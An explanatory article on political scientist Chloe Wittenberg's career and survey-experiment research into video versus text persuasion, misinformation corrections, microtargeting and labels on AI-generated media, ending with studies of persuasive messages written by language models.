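# Chloe Wittenberg's career and research on political persuasion, misinformation and AI-generated media

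## Training, posts and coauthors

Chloe Wittenberg is a political scientist who studies how political messages change people's opinions and how much the medium matters. In her main experiments, she compared how well video and text persuade people on political topics. She has also studied microtargeting, in which a campaign uses data about each person to choose which message to show them, and the labels that social media companies put on AI-generated images. She received her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. Her latest known post is as a research scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

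Much of this research depends on distinguishing persuasion from credibility. Persuasion is a change in attitudes or intended behaviour caused by a message, while credibility is how much people believe that a message or image is genuine and accurate. A viewer can believe a video is authentic without changing their opinion.

### Education and posts

Wittenberg studied at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, where courses in political science and psychology "opened my eyes to a whole new way of understanding political belief systems", she said in an MIT profile, *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* (Zimmerman, 2023). She joined an interdisciplinary programme on the roots of peace and conflict, and wrote her thesis on how people form opinions about conflicts abroad and the media's role in this. For the thesis she ran laboratory experiments and closely analysed texts, looking for links between media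 narratives and public opinion. She combined methods in a similar way in her doctorate, but the texts she analysed were Facebook posts.

Wittenberg's first job was as a research analyst at the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that studies how charitable foundations work. She worked there for three years. According to Zimmerman, she sharpened her skills in survey design and analysis there, then returned to academia to learn more about how best to measure public opinion.

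Wittenberg came to MIT in 2017 and joined the Political Experiments Research Lab, directed by the political scientist Adam Berinsky. Her topic grew out of alarm over deepfakes, synthetic videos that can show people saying or doing things they never did. Many commentators assumed that these videos would shape beliefs in a way no earlier forgery had. Wittenberg noticed that they were also assuming that video in general persuades better than other forms of information, and that researchers had little evidence on whether it does. "[W]e still know surprisingly little about how individuals process political video versus text," she told MIT News in November 2021, when the project's first paper appeared with her as lead author.

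Wittenberg (2023) titled her dissertation *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, after Marshall McLuhan's phrase. It draws on eight survey experiments with more than 20,000 adults in the United States and over 150 messages, and on a large set of political Facebook posts spanning five years. Her central finding was that people considered political videos much more believable than transcripts of them, but watching changed their attitudes only slightly more than reading did. Berinsky was her adviser. She defended the dissertation in the summer of 2023, and MIT dates the doctorate to September of that year. MIT Political Science's *Congratulations Political Science graduates!* includes her among the PhDs for fall 2023 and spring 2024.

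By October 2023 she was a postdoctoral researcher in the same department. Her next major paper, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments on AI labels. It lists her under the MIT Sloan School of Management, the university's business school, where her coauthor David Rand also worked, but does not give her job title.

She has since left for industry. In December 2025, the *People* page of the MIT Political Experiments Research Lab listed her among its past affiliates and assistants as "Research Scientist at Meta; former MIT PERL RA" (research assistant). MIT Political Science's *Visitors* page, which covers postdoctoral researchers and visiting scholars, did not list her in November 2026.

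Wittenberg's move to Meta bears on how one reads the labelling research, since Meta is one of the companies that label AI-generated content. She and her colleagues disclosed in their statement of competing interests that she became an employee of Meta after carrying out the research. They ran the two experiments in October and December 2023, and *PNAS Nexus* received the manuscript in September 2024 and published it in May 2025. The disclosure gives no starting date, so it is unclear whether she was already at Meta during the revisions. Still, the team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data, and put the data and code online so that other researchers can rerun the analysis. These precautions leave a later employer little room to affect the results, though they do less to constrain how the team interpreted them.

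Two MIT programmes paid for the study. Her coauthors Rand and Berinsky disclosed that they had both previously received research funding from Google, and that Rand had also received it from Meta.

### Coauthors

Berinsky and Rand have worked with Wittenberg on video, microtargeting and AI labels, her three main lines of research. Berinsky is the Mitsui Professor of Political Science at MIT. He specialises in political behaviour and public opinion and has more than 25 years of experience in survey design, according to the MIT Club of Northern California's *Adam Berinsky*. He had been studying political rumours and misinformation for about a decade when he published *Political Rumors: Why We Accept Misinformation and How to Fight It* in 2023. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Adam J. Berinsky* describes his interest in what researchers can and cannot learn about public opinion from surveys.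 That interest is useful in an adviser to Wittenberg, because her evidence comes mostly from surveys.

Rand comes from outside political science. In 2023 he was the Erwin H. Schell Professor at MIT Sloan and a professor of management science and of brain and cognitive sciences, and he ran the Human Cooperation Lab. He and Berinsky had already worked together on misinformation research. Berinsky's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a $737,381 National Science Foundation grant that the two shared for "Promoting Accurate Information on Social Media" from 2021 to 2023, during Wittenberg's doctoral years. They also shared a smaller grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation with Gordon Pennycook and Drazen Prelec.

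Ben Tappin, who studies political persuasion, worked with Wittenberg on the first video experiments and was the first author of the microtargeting study. In June 2023, MIT News described him as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of London who was affiliated with Rand's group at MIT. Luke Hewitt, who had received his doctorate from MIT in 2022 and was then a visiting scholar at Stanford, joined them for the microtargeting study. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Tappin and six others, including Broockman, analysed an archive of 146 advertising experiments that campaigns had run for their own use.

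Wittenberg, Berinsky and Rand worked on the labelling study with two people who had not worked on the earlier papers, Ziv Epstein and Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski. Epstein was affiliated with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI and the MIT Media Lab. Péloquin-Skulski was a graduate student in political science at MIT and a member of Berinsky's lab, as Wittenberg had been.

### How a survey experiment works

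Nearly all of Wittenberg's evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. An ordinary survey can show that people who watch a lot of political video hold different opinions from people who read the news, but it cannot show that the video causes the difference, because the two groups also differ in age, education, party and other ways.

In the first of the two labelling experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues recruited 3,223 Americans through an online panel and showed each of them one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. One post claimed that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The researchers randomly chose whether each respondent's post carried a warning label. Respondents who saw no label formed the control group, which showed how much people believe such posts without a warning. All respondents then did some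 unrelated tasks to take their minds off the post before rating their belief in its claim on a five-point scale.

Because people were assigned to groups at random, the groups should contain much the same mix of young and old, Democrats and Republicans, trusting and suspicious people. If belief is lower among those who saw a label, the label is the likely cause. This reasoning fails if more people drop out of the survey in one group than in the other, because those who remain are no longer comparable. The team checked for this and found only small differences in dropout between the groups.

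Belief turned out to be lower with a label, by 0.21 standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, and researchers use it as a common unit so that they can compare questions with different scales. The calculation is short:

effect in SD = (average with label − average without label) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.25 points (a made-up but realistic figure), an effect of −0.2 SD lowers the average by a quarter of a point. The average would fall by the same amount if one respondent in four moved down one step, say from "4" to "3", and everyone else stayed put. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the label will be more sceptical than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label did nothing.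 Because the two groups' answers still mostly overlap, this shift is nearly invisible in any single conversation, though it is real across a large population.

An estimate like this also depends partly on chance, since a second random assignment would have put different people in the control group. The confidence interval reflects that uncertainty by giving the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. For the effect of −0.21 SD, the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to −0.12, which excludes zero, so the effect is statistically significant. The same respondents said they were 0.07 SD less likely to comment on a labelled post, but that interval runs from −0.16 to 0.02. Because it includes zero, the data are compatible with both a small reduction and no reduction, and the result does not prove that labels have no effect on commenting.

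The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of people. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, the 95% margin on either side of the estimate, in SD, is roughly

1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The experiment had one control group and four groups with different labels. If the five were about equal in size, about 645 people saw no label and 2,578 saw one, and the formula gives a margin of 0.09, which is very close to the published interval. With only 200 respondents, split in the same proportions, the margin would have been 0.35, and an effect of 0.21 SD would have been indistinguishable from zero. Wittenberg and her coauthors recruit thousands of people for each study because the effects they look for are small, and the differences between two kinds of message, such as a video and its transcript, are even smaller.

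The labelling study's large sample does not remove all of its limitations. The provider selected volunteers to match the United States population in age, gender, ethnicity and region, but they may differ from other Americans in other ways, such as how much time they spend online. Respondents also knew that they were taking a survey, looked at a single post instead of scrolling past hundreds, and reported what they would do with it, which only approximates what people do on their own phones.

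Wittenberg's designs deal more fully with the problem of testing too few messages. Results from a single message may not apply to others. If viewers of one clip on gun control change their minds more than readers of its transcript, the cause might be moving music or a gifted speaker, and another clip might not have the same effect. Wittenberg and her coauthors therefore used many messages in each experiment: nearly 75 advertisements and news videos in the first video study, 14 posts in the first labelling experiment and 29 in the second. In the labelling experiments they also adjusted for which post each respondent had seen, so that they would not mistake the effect of an unusually believable post for the effect of a label.

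## Correcting misinformation and comparing video with text

*Misinformation and Its Correction*, a 2020 review by Wittenberg and Berinsky, covers research on why people continue to believe false claims after hearing a correction. It considers whether corrections work only partly and whether they sometimes backfire by strengthening the false belief. Research since then has found that corrections often work partly and very rarely backfire.

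They counted any inaccurate or unsupported claim as misinformation, whether or not the person spreading it meant to deceive, because researchers can rarely establish intent.

### Why corrected claims linger

Corrections only partly succeed. People who remember that a claim was retracted still use it in their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. They first learn that volatile chemicals in a closet caused the fire, and later that the closet was empty. When asked about the fire afterwards, they may recall that the closet was empty and still reason as if the chemicals had been there.

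Wittenberg and Berinsky give two explanations for why misinformation can keep influencing people after it is corrected. The first is that people build a mental model of an event, and a retraction leaves a gap in it. If a report that chemicals caused a fire is retracted, for example, the model no longer explains the fire. This fits the finding that corrections usually work better when they supply another cause, such as faulty wiring, than when they only deny the original one. The second explanation is that people recall a familiar claim automatically but need effort to remember that it was false.

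They doubted that the results of the fire experiments apply neatly to politics. The same source usually gives both the false report and the correction, whereas politicians who spread a falsehood rarely correct it themselves. The stories are also fictional and involve no party loyalties. The political scientist Emily Thorson had come closer to real politics with her work on "belief echoes", in which a false charge goes on affecting people's attitudes even after they accept that it is false. Some of them reason that if a politician has faced one charge, other charges against that politician are probably true.

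### Whether corrections backfire

Wittenberg and Berinsky distinguished two kinds of backfire. In worldview backfire, a correction threatens someone's political beliefs, so they think up counterarguments and become more convinced of the false claim. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some corrections had strengthened false beliefs among Republicans. Familiarity backfire can occur without a political motive, because a correction usually repeats the false claim, which makes it feel familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign of truth. In one experiment with a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine, readers could tell the two apart right after reading it, but after a short break they mistook myths for facts more often than facts for myths.

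By 2020 other researchers had looked for worldview backfire and mostly failed to find it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found little evidence of it across many divisive issues, even when they reused Nyhan and Reifler's wording. Wittenberg and Berinsky called its existence "an open question" and gave reasons why experiments might miss it. For example, most researchers measured belief within minutes of the correction, so they could not detect a backfire that took days to develop.

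Wittenberg and Berinsky also questioned the usual practice of comparing people who hear a rumour and its correction with people who hear only the rumour. In an invented example, 20% of people believe a rumour when nobody brings it up, 35% after hearing it again, and 25% after hearing it again with a correction. The correction lowers belief by 10 points among people who hear the rumour again, but a fact-checker who raises the subject unprompted increases belief by 5 points. For rumours that have already spread widely, such as the one about Barack Obama's citizenship, they thought it might be better to compare a correction with saying nothing.

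Later work has cast doubt on the backfire effect. Nyhan, one of its discoverers, wrote in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that researchers and journalists had exaggerated his finding, and that corrections typically make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Some of the earlier evidence may have been noise. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) linked apparent backfire to questions that the same person answers differently at different times. On such questions, some people will seem to believe a claim more after a correction just by chance.

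Evidence for familiarity backfire is also weak. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce an earlier report of it. *Familiarity backfire effects?*, by Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, used false stories about companies to measure the effects of repetition and correction separately in five studies with 4,337 participants. Repeating a story raised belief in it, but in no study by more than the correction lowered it. A label calling the story "false" worked better than one calling it "disputed".

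In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of measuring too soon by following up with participants later. They showed fact-checks of rumours about the 2024 Paris Olympics to 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa, and questioned them again after the Games. They found no evidence of backfire (estimated effect 0.048 SD), but people who had seen the fact-checks became slightly more likely to think that others believed the rumours (0.125 SD). They also cite earlier evidence that fact-checks from political opponents are more likely to backfire, so backfire may still occur in narrow circumstances.

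The choice of baseline came up again in a dispute over science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín had combined 245 effects from 75 studies and found that corrections helped by only 0.11 SD on average, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined how far a correction lowers belief with how much false belief remains compared with people who never met the claim. Averaging a gain with a shortfall pulls the result towards zero. The meta-analysts answered in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that combining unlike effects is normal in their field and that they had adjusted for the statistical dependence between the effects. Butler and colleagues have the stronger case, because a fact-checker needs to know whether a correction lowers belief,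 and the pooled figure does not measure that separately. Even the disputed average does not support a general backfire effect.

A correction also has to reach people. Wittenberg and Berinsky noted that few people visit fact-checking sites unprompted, and that partisans tend to share the fact-checks that suit them. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026), an analysis of how a Japanese vaccine rumour spread on X, similarly cautions that corrections may circulate only among people who already agree with them, or that opponents may quote them to attack them.

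Wittenberg also gave a talk in 2020, on work then in progress, about people's moral approval of misinformation from politicians.

According to the review chapter, corrections often made people's factual beliefs more accurate but had little effect on their policy preferences or their opinion of the politician concerned, a finding that anticipates her work on video.

### Video against transcript

People alarmed about deepfakes assumed that video persuades better than text, but earlier research gave little reason to think so. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues pointed out in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021) that newspaper opinion pieces had produced sizable and lasting changes in policy attitudes, while political advertisements, mostly on video, had small and brief effects on how people voted or rated candidates. The studies measured different things, and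 people may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies, so these results may not mean that text is more persuasive.

To compare video and text fairly, the team presented the same content in both. They ran two experiments in the spring of 2021, with 7,609 Americans and 72 messages in all. In the first, they asked each of 4,266 respondents about four of 48 professionally produced political advertisements on issues such as climate change, health care and the minimum wage. In the second, they asked each of 3,343 respondents about three of 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about Covid-19. Some of these clips were political and others were not, such as one demonstrating the benefits of handwashing.

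For each message, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to watch the clip, read a transcript or receive no information. The transcript included every spoken word and described the important visual details, so any difference between watching and reading should come from the medium. The same person could watch one message, read the next and be in the control group for a third, so the study produced 26,584 observations, far more than the number of respondents.

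They then asked separately about belief and attitude. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, they asked how far people believed that he "actually said that tuition to public colleges and universities should be free", and whether they themselves agreed that it should be. The control group had seen no message, so it answered only the attitude question. Other questions covered sharing, interest in the topic and, in the first experiment, its importance.

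The table gives the advantage of video over the transcript in standard deviations. The brackets show 95% Bayesian credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the average effect, given the data and the statistical model.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 [0.23, 0.30] | 0.28 [0.23, 0.33] |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 [0.05, 0.11] | 0.11 [0.07, 0.16] |
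| Willingness to share it | 0.08 [0.05, 0.10] | 0.08 [0.03, 0.12] |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 [−0.01, 0.04] | 0.01 [−0.03, 0.05] |
| Importance of the topic | 0.04 [0.01, 0.07] | Not asked |

Video was clearly more believable than text, but its advantage in changing attitudes was only about a third as large as its advantage in believability in the first experiment (0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31) and two-fifths as large in the second (0.11 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.39). If answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, as in the earlier example, 0.08 SD is a tenth of a point, which is how far the average would move if one viewer in ten went up one step.

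The transcripts also persuaded people, moving readers towards the message by 0.07 SD [0.04, 0.11] in the first experiment and 0.14 SD [0.08, 0.20] in the second, compared with the control group. Adding video's advantage over text to these figures gives a total effect for video of about 0.15 and 0.25 SD. Roughly half of video's effect, or a little more, therefore came from information that was also in the transcripts.

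The pattern held across messages and people. The largest advantage over text that any clip had in persuasion was smaller than the smallest advantage any clip had in credibility. This comparison somewhat overstates the consistency across clips, because the statistical model pulls each clip's estimate towards the average. The researchers also found no consistent differences in persuasion by age, party, political knowledge, digital literacy or tendency to reflect before answering.

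However, these viewers were unusually attentive, so the results apply to people who play a video with the sound on and follow it to the end. Respondents had to answer questions about a test clip to show that they had watched and listened to it. In the first experiment, 7,982 people agreed to take part, but only 4,629 passed the technical checks.

The transcripts may also have made text seem less persuasive than it is. Few people choose to read campaign transcripts, and a well-written article might persuade more. Wittenberg and colleagues accepted this limitation to keep the information identical, and said that they had probably overestimated video's advantage as a result.

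### Why credibility adds so little persuasion

In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, Rand explained the distinction with an advertisement for stain remover, in which a stained shirt comes out of the wash clean. Whether viewers believe this really happened is separate from how much they want to buy the product, since someone can be sure the footage is real but have no use for stain remover.

With political messages, too, believing that a politician said something is different from being persuaded by it. A viewer who is certain from the footage that Sanders called for free tuition still has to decide whether it would be fair or affordable. A reader who half suspects that the transcript is inaccurate can still find the argument convincing, because its merits don't depend on who made it. Many of the advertisements also dealt with issues on which people already had strong opinions.

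A rough formula shows how a large gain in belief can shrink on its way to an attitude:

attitude gain from video ≈ (gain in belief × influence of that belief on the attitude) + other effects of video

In the first experiment, video raised belief by 0.26 SD and agreement by 0.08 SD. If music, faces and other features of video did not weaken the message, a 1 SD increase in belief raised agreement by at most about 0.3 SD. If those features helped to persuade people, the effect of belief was smaller. The experiment gives only an upper bound because the researchers randomised the medium but not belief. They also could not tell which features of video persuaded people.

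Believing that a video is real would matter much more if the event it shows were itself the reason to change one's mind. For example, a voter's opinion of a mayor may depend almost entirely on whether the voter thinks a video of the mayor taking a bribe is real. The 2021 experiments included mostly arguments and policy claims, so they offer little insight into video as evidence of wrongdoing.

### Lasting effects and the pull of video

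In her dissertation, Wittenberg tested whether video becomes more persuasive than text after a delay, as it might if people remember what they watch better than what they read. She questioned over 2,000 Americans immediately after they saw a message and again several days later. Both video and text changed their policy opinions, and the changes persisted at the second interview. Wittenberg told Zimmerman that the effects "eroded slightly over time" but that there were "virtually no differences" between the two media on either occasion.

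That result rules out a large delayed advantage for video, though probably not a small one. By the margin-of-error formula given earlier, two groups of 1,000 people produce a margin of about 0.09 SD, as large as the advantage in the first video experiment. Having each person respond to several messages would narrow the margin. A few days is also short compared with an election campaign.

A more serious objection is that the experiments forced people to pay attention. On a phone, people choose what to watch and scroll past most of what they see. If video gets more of them to stop and watch, it could change more minds in total even if its effect on each viewer is only slightly larger. If a clip reached twice as many people as an article, and the two had the effects found in the advertising experiment (about 0.15 SD for video and 0.07 SD for text), the clip would have about four times the total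 effect (2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4.3).

Wittenberg took up this objection in the last part of *Is the Medium Still the Message?* In five years of political posts on Facebook, videos tended to attract more attention than text-based news articles. But in a controlled experiment where people chose what political material to read, watch and share, they showed no consistent preference for video.

The Facebook data come from real behaviour, but they cannot isolate the effect of the medium. The videos and articles may have differed in topic, tone and publisher, and Facebook's ranking may have shown some posts to more people. The controlled choices remove much of this variation, but people choosing carefully in a survey may not behave like people scrolling through a feed, where a moving image can catch their eye before they decide what to look at. The dissertation therefore weakens the claim that people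 simply prefer video, but video may still reach more of them in practice. Campaigns have reason to care about that reach even if they accept all her findings on persuasion.

### What the results leave open about AI-generated video

As far as the researchers knew, every clip in the 2021 experiments was authentic, and they told respondents so at the end. Wittenberg and colleagues suggested that fears about the unique persuasiveness of deepfakes "may be somewhat premature", but they also called for tests with deepfakes and crudely edited footage. Some press coverage went further and treated the study as evidence that manipulated video was less of a concern. Hendrix (2021), in *Video may be more believable than text, but not necessarily more persuasive*, objected that the study had not found this. Rand told Hendrix that he was less worried about deepfakes because of the research, but still "not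 not worried".

More recent experiments with AI-generated video support his caution. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. They asked whether he was guilty, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). In their second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14. A specific warning beforehand that the video was a deepfake cut this to 0.62. People who saw a version with the confession drowned out by background noise averaged −0.29, so the warning removed most of the video's influence but left a substantial part. Even participants who said they believed the warning relied on the confession.

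This is the continued influence effect again, with a video instead of a written report. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have treated the video as part of the fictional story they had to judge. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger experiment that also used a fictional case, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Most of their 1,250 British participants saw an AI-generated witness accuse a politician of a hit-and-run. The accusation made people more likely to think him guilty, and a warning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

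Both results are consistent with Wittenberg's. In both cases the video was the evidence for a factual judgement, where a gain in credibility should matter most. The experiments also did not include a written version of the same accusation, so they cannot show whether AI-generated video is more persuasive than AI-generated text.

Her experiments cannot settle that either, and they leave out a second way AI could matter. They keep the message the same and change only the medium. But a campaign with a video generator can cheaply produce a scene that no camera recorded, and there may be no authentic message to compare it with. The relevant comparison is then between seeing the fabrication and seeing nothing, and the total effect depends on how many such videos people see and what claims they contain.

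## Message targeting and partisan media

Political campaigns must decide who sees which message. Targeting became a public concern after the 2016 US election, when people learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim messages at particular voters. It was much less clear whether those messages had worked. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) estimated what a campaign gains from targeting compared with simpler ways of choosing an advertisement.

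### The microtargeting study

The team ran its experiments in 2022 through Lucid, an online survey platform. It began with a pretest of more than 23,000 people that used two imaginary campaigns. One supported the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, President Biden's immigration bill, and the other opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. Each respondent either watched one of many video advertisements about the policy or, in the control group, received only basic information about it.

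The researchers then trained a machine learning model on the pretest data to predict which advertisement would work best on each person. Some versions used one trait, such as party affiliation, and others used up to four, such as ideology, age and moral values.

Finally, they tested the model on more than 5,000 new respondents. Apart from a control group, these people saw a randomly chosen advertisement, the advertisement that had done best overall in the pretest, or the one the model predicted would suit them. Using new people matters because the winner of any pretest leads partly by luck. A model that searches many pairings of advertisements and traits will pick up even more lucky results, which won't recur with new viewers.

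Targeting by one trait was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement, according to MIT News. That figure is an average across campaigns with very different results. On immigration, targeted messages were more than twice as persuasive as the single best one, according to a summary of the paper by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, so the advantage on basic income must have been well below 70%. The figure is also relative, so if the best advertisement moved opinion by 3 points on a 100-point scale (an invented number), a targeted one would move it by about 5. Rand concluded that campaigns that don't target may be wasting persuasive power, but that targeting is "clearly not mind control".

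Adding more traits brought no further gain, which fits poorly with the popular view that microtargeting works because campaigns know a great deal about each voter.

### When targeting beats the best single message

An example with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. A campaign has two advertisements and an audience that is 60% Democratic and 40% Republican. The table shows by how many points each advertisement moves opinion.

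| | Democrats | Republicans | Whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement A | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Advertisement B | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |

Choosing at random moves opinion by 3.6 points on average, and showing everyone A moves it by 4.0. Showing A to Democrats and B to Republicans moves it by 5.6 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5), which is 40% better than A alone. In general,

gain from targeting = sum over groups of: group's share × (effect of the group's best ad − effect on that group of the best ad overall)

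Here Democrats contribute nothing, since they would have seen A anyway, and Republicans contribute 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 1.6 points.

Now suppose A moves Republicans by 3 points and B moves them by only 2. Democrats still respond to A twice as strongly as Republicans do, but A is the better choice for both parties, so the gain from targeting is zero. Targeting helps only if groups differ in which message persuades them most, not just in how persuadable they are.

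Targeting can also do worse than showing everyone the same advertisement. In this second case, if a noisy pretest makes B look better for Republicans, the campaign gets 4.4 points instead of the 4.8 it would get by showing everyone A. This risk grows with the number of traits. Suppose 800 people see each advertisement in the pretest. By the margin-of-error formula given earlier, a comparison of two advertisements has a margin of about 0.10 SD across everyone and 0.14 SD within each of two equal groups. Four yes-or-no traits split the audience into 16 groups of 50, where the margin is 0.39 SD, several times larger than most differences between political messages. A good model can use data from all the groups to improve the estimate for each one, but it cannot make up for all the missing data. That may be why extra traits did not help Tappin and colleagues, though those traits may also have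 had little bearing on which advertisement worked.

In their second experiment, the campaign chose which policy to talk about, rather than which argument to make about a single policy. It had professionally produced videos on several issues, all pushing opinion to the left, and could show each person a video on the issue where that person seemed easiest to persuade. This targeting worked no better than showing everyone the same well-tested advertisement, but it clearly worked better than broadcasting advertisements without any pretest.

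In that setting, the benefit came from testing, and tailoring added nothing detectable. There is reason to expect large gains from testing alone because, as Stafford writes in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, campaign staff tend to be more political, younger and more cosmopolitan than swing voters, and they mistake what works on themselves for what works on others. A British survey experiment on climate policy, described on the LSE Impact Blog (2025), also led its researchers to favour broad appeals over different messages for different people.

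A real campaign would probably gain less from microtargeting than the immigration result suggests. Rand pointed out that a company selling products online learns who bought them and can keep adjusting its targeting, but a campaign rarely finds out whose opinion changed. A campaign must also get the right advertisement to the right person, which the survey software did automatically. Wittenberg said researchers need to understand "not just whether microtargeting is effective, but also when".

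### Who is persuaded by partisan media

Targeting depends on sorting people correctly, and Wittenberg had meanwhile been working on a study whose results varied with how people were sorted. *Media Measurement Matters* (2023) examines whose opinions are changed by Fox News, a conservative American news channel, and MSNBC, a liberal one. Her coauthors were Matthew Baum and Justin de Benedictis-Kessner of Harvard and Adam Berinsky and Teppei Yamamoto of MIT.

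*Persuading the Enemy* (2019), an earlier study by the same four without her, relied on what people said they liked to watch. People may misremember their habits or answer in a way that expresses their political identity, so the new study also used records of what its participants read online.

In February 2018 the team surveyed 3,513 American adults through comScore, a media analytics company whose panel members agree to have software track their browsing. Respondents first said whether they preferred Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, the entertainment option. After some distracting tasks, half chose which of the three to read, and the other half read two articles from a randomly assigned source. The estimates of persuasion come from the 1,757 people who were randomly assigned a source. The Fox News and MSNBC articles covered charter schools and school vouchers from opposite sides, and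 the entertainment articles gave tips on grocery shopping. The researchers adapted all the articles from real reports. Everyone then answered twelve questions about education policy.

For the browsing measure, the researchers averaged the political slant of the news sites each person visited in the month before the survey. The slant scores came from earlier research on Facebook, which rated each site by the politics of the users who shared its links. Scores run from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), with the *New York Times* at −0.55, CNN at −0.27 and Fox News at 0.78. The researchers classified a person's news diet as liberal if its average was to the left of CNN, conservative if it was to the right of Yahoo News (0.05), and moderate if in between.

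People's stated media preferences matched their online reading only loosely. Among those with the most conservative media diets, 64% said they preferred Fox News. Site visits by people who preferred Fox News and people who preferred MSNBC overlapped by 0.64, on a scale from 0 (no overlap in the sites' political slant) to 1 (an identical mix). Wittenberg said in MIT's *In online news, do mouse clicks speak louder than words?* that people's survey answers "may not be a perfect representation of their actual media habits".

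The two measures also gave different results for who was persuaded. The table shows how attitudes changed compared with those of people who read about groceries.

| Group | After Fox News articles | After MSNBC articles |
|---|---|---|
| Said they prefer MSNBC | Marginally more conservative | No detectable change |
| Said they prefer Fox News | No detectable change | Marginally more liberal |
| Said they prefer entertainment | No detectable change | More liberal |
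| Liberal news diet | No detectable change | More liberal |
| Moderate news diet | More conservative | Slightly more liberal, not significant |
| Conservative news diet | Marginally more conservative | No detectable change |
| Read the least news | More conservative | More liberal |

When people are grouped by the media they say they prefer, partisan outlets seem to persuade the other side a little, which would pull opinion towards the middle. When the same people, with the same answers about schools, are grouped by what they read, the outlets seem to persuade mostly those who already lean their way, which would push opinion apart.

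One plausible explanation is that people who answer "Fox News" in a survey include both devoted readers of conservative sites and people who mostly read Yahoo and CNN. If the second group is open to both sides, as people with moderate media diets seemed to be, it could account for MSNBC's apparent effect on Fox News fans.

The browsing measure is also flawed because it leaves out television, a serious gap when the outlets are cable channels, and because a visit to a news site may have nothing to do with politics. When Wittenberg and colleagues counted only pages likely to contain hard news, neither outlet reliably persuaded people with liberal or conservative media diets. This result undercuts the idea that partisan outlets make their regular political readers more extreme.

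The groups were also small. Dividing 1,757 people by three sources and three types of reader gives nine groups of about 195 if they are equal, so the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 0.20 standard deviations. An effect as small as video's advantage over text would usually go undetected. The researchers acknowledge that many of the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They also chose education because it divided the parties less than other issues, so the results may not carry over to an issue like abortion. The mismatch between stated preferences and browsing is much better supported than any single row of the table. The finding that people who read little news respond to both outlets fits a long line of research on people who pay little attention to politics.

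### Messages written by language models

Tappin and colleagues could choose only among existing advertisements. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write a new message for each person in seconds. Other researchers, without Wittenberg, have tested whether this makes tailoring more effective.

Large language models can persuade people without tailoring messages to them. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in late 2022 using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On a 101-point scale, the models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Messages by ordinary people raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, and the differences between the effects of human and model messages were not statistically significant. In the weapons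 experiment, 94% of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it.

The benefit of tailoring messages to individual readers has been harder to show. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages to suit details such as a reader's age, occupation and party. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the best untailored message by 6.20. The difference was not significant (P = 0.226), so the untailored message may not be better, but the result does not support the idea that tailoring helps.

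Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with GPT-4. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration (1,862 people) and another on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). GPT-4 tried to move each person away from their starting position with a generic message, a message tailored to their survey answers, or a six-turn conversation. In the conversations, it either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and none clearly outperformed the others, although the researchers had expected the generic message to do worst and motivational interviewing to do best.

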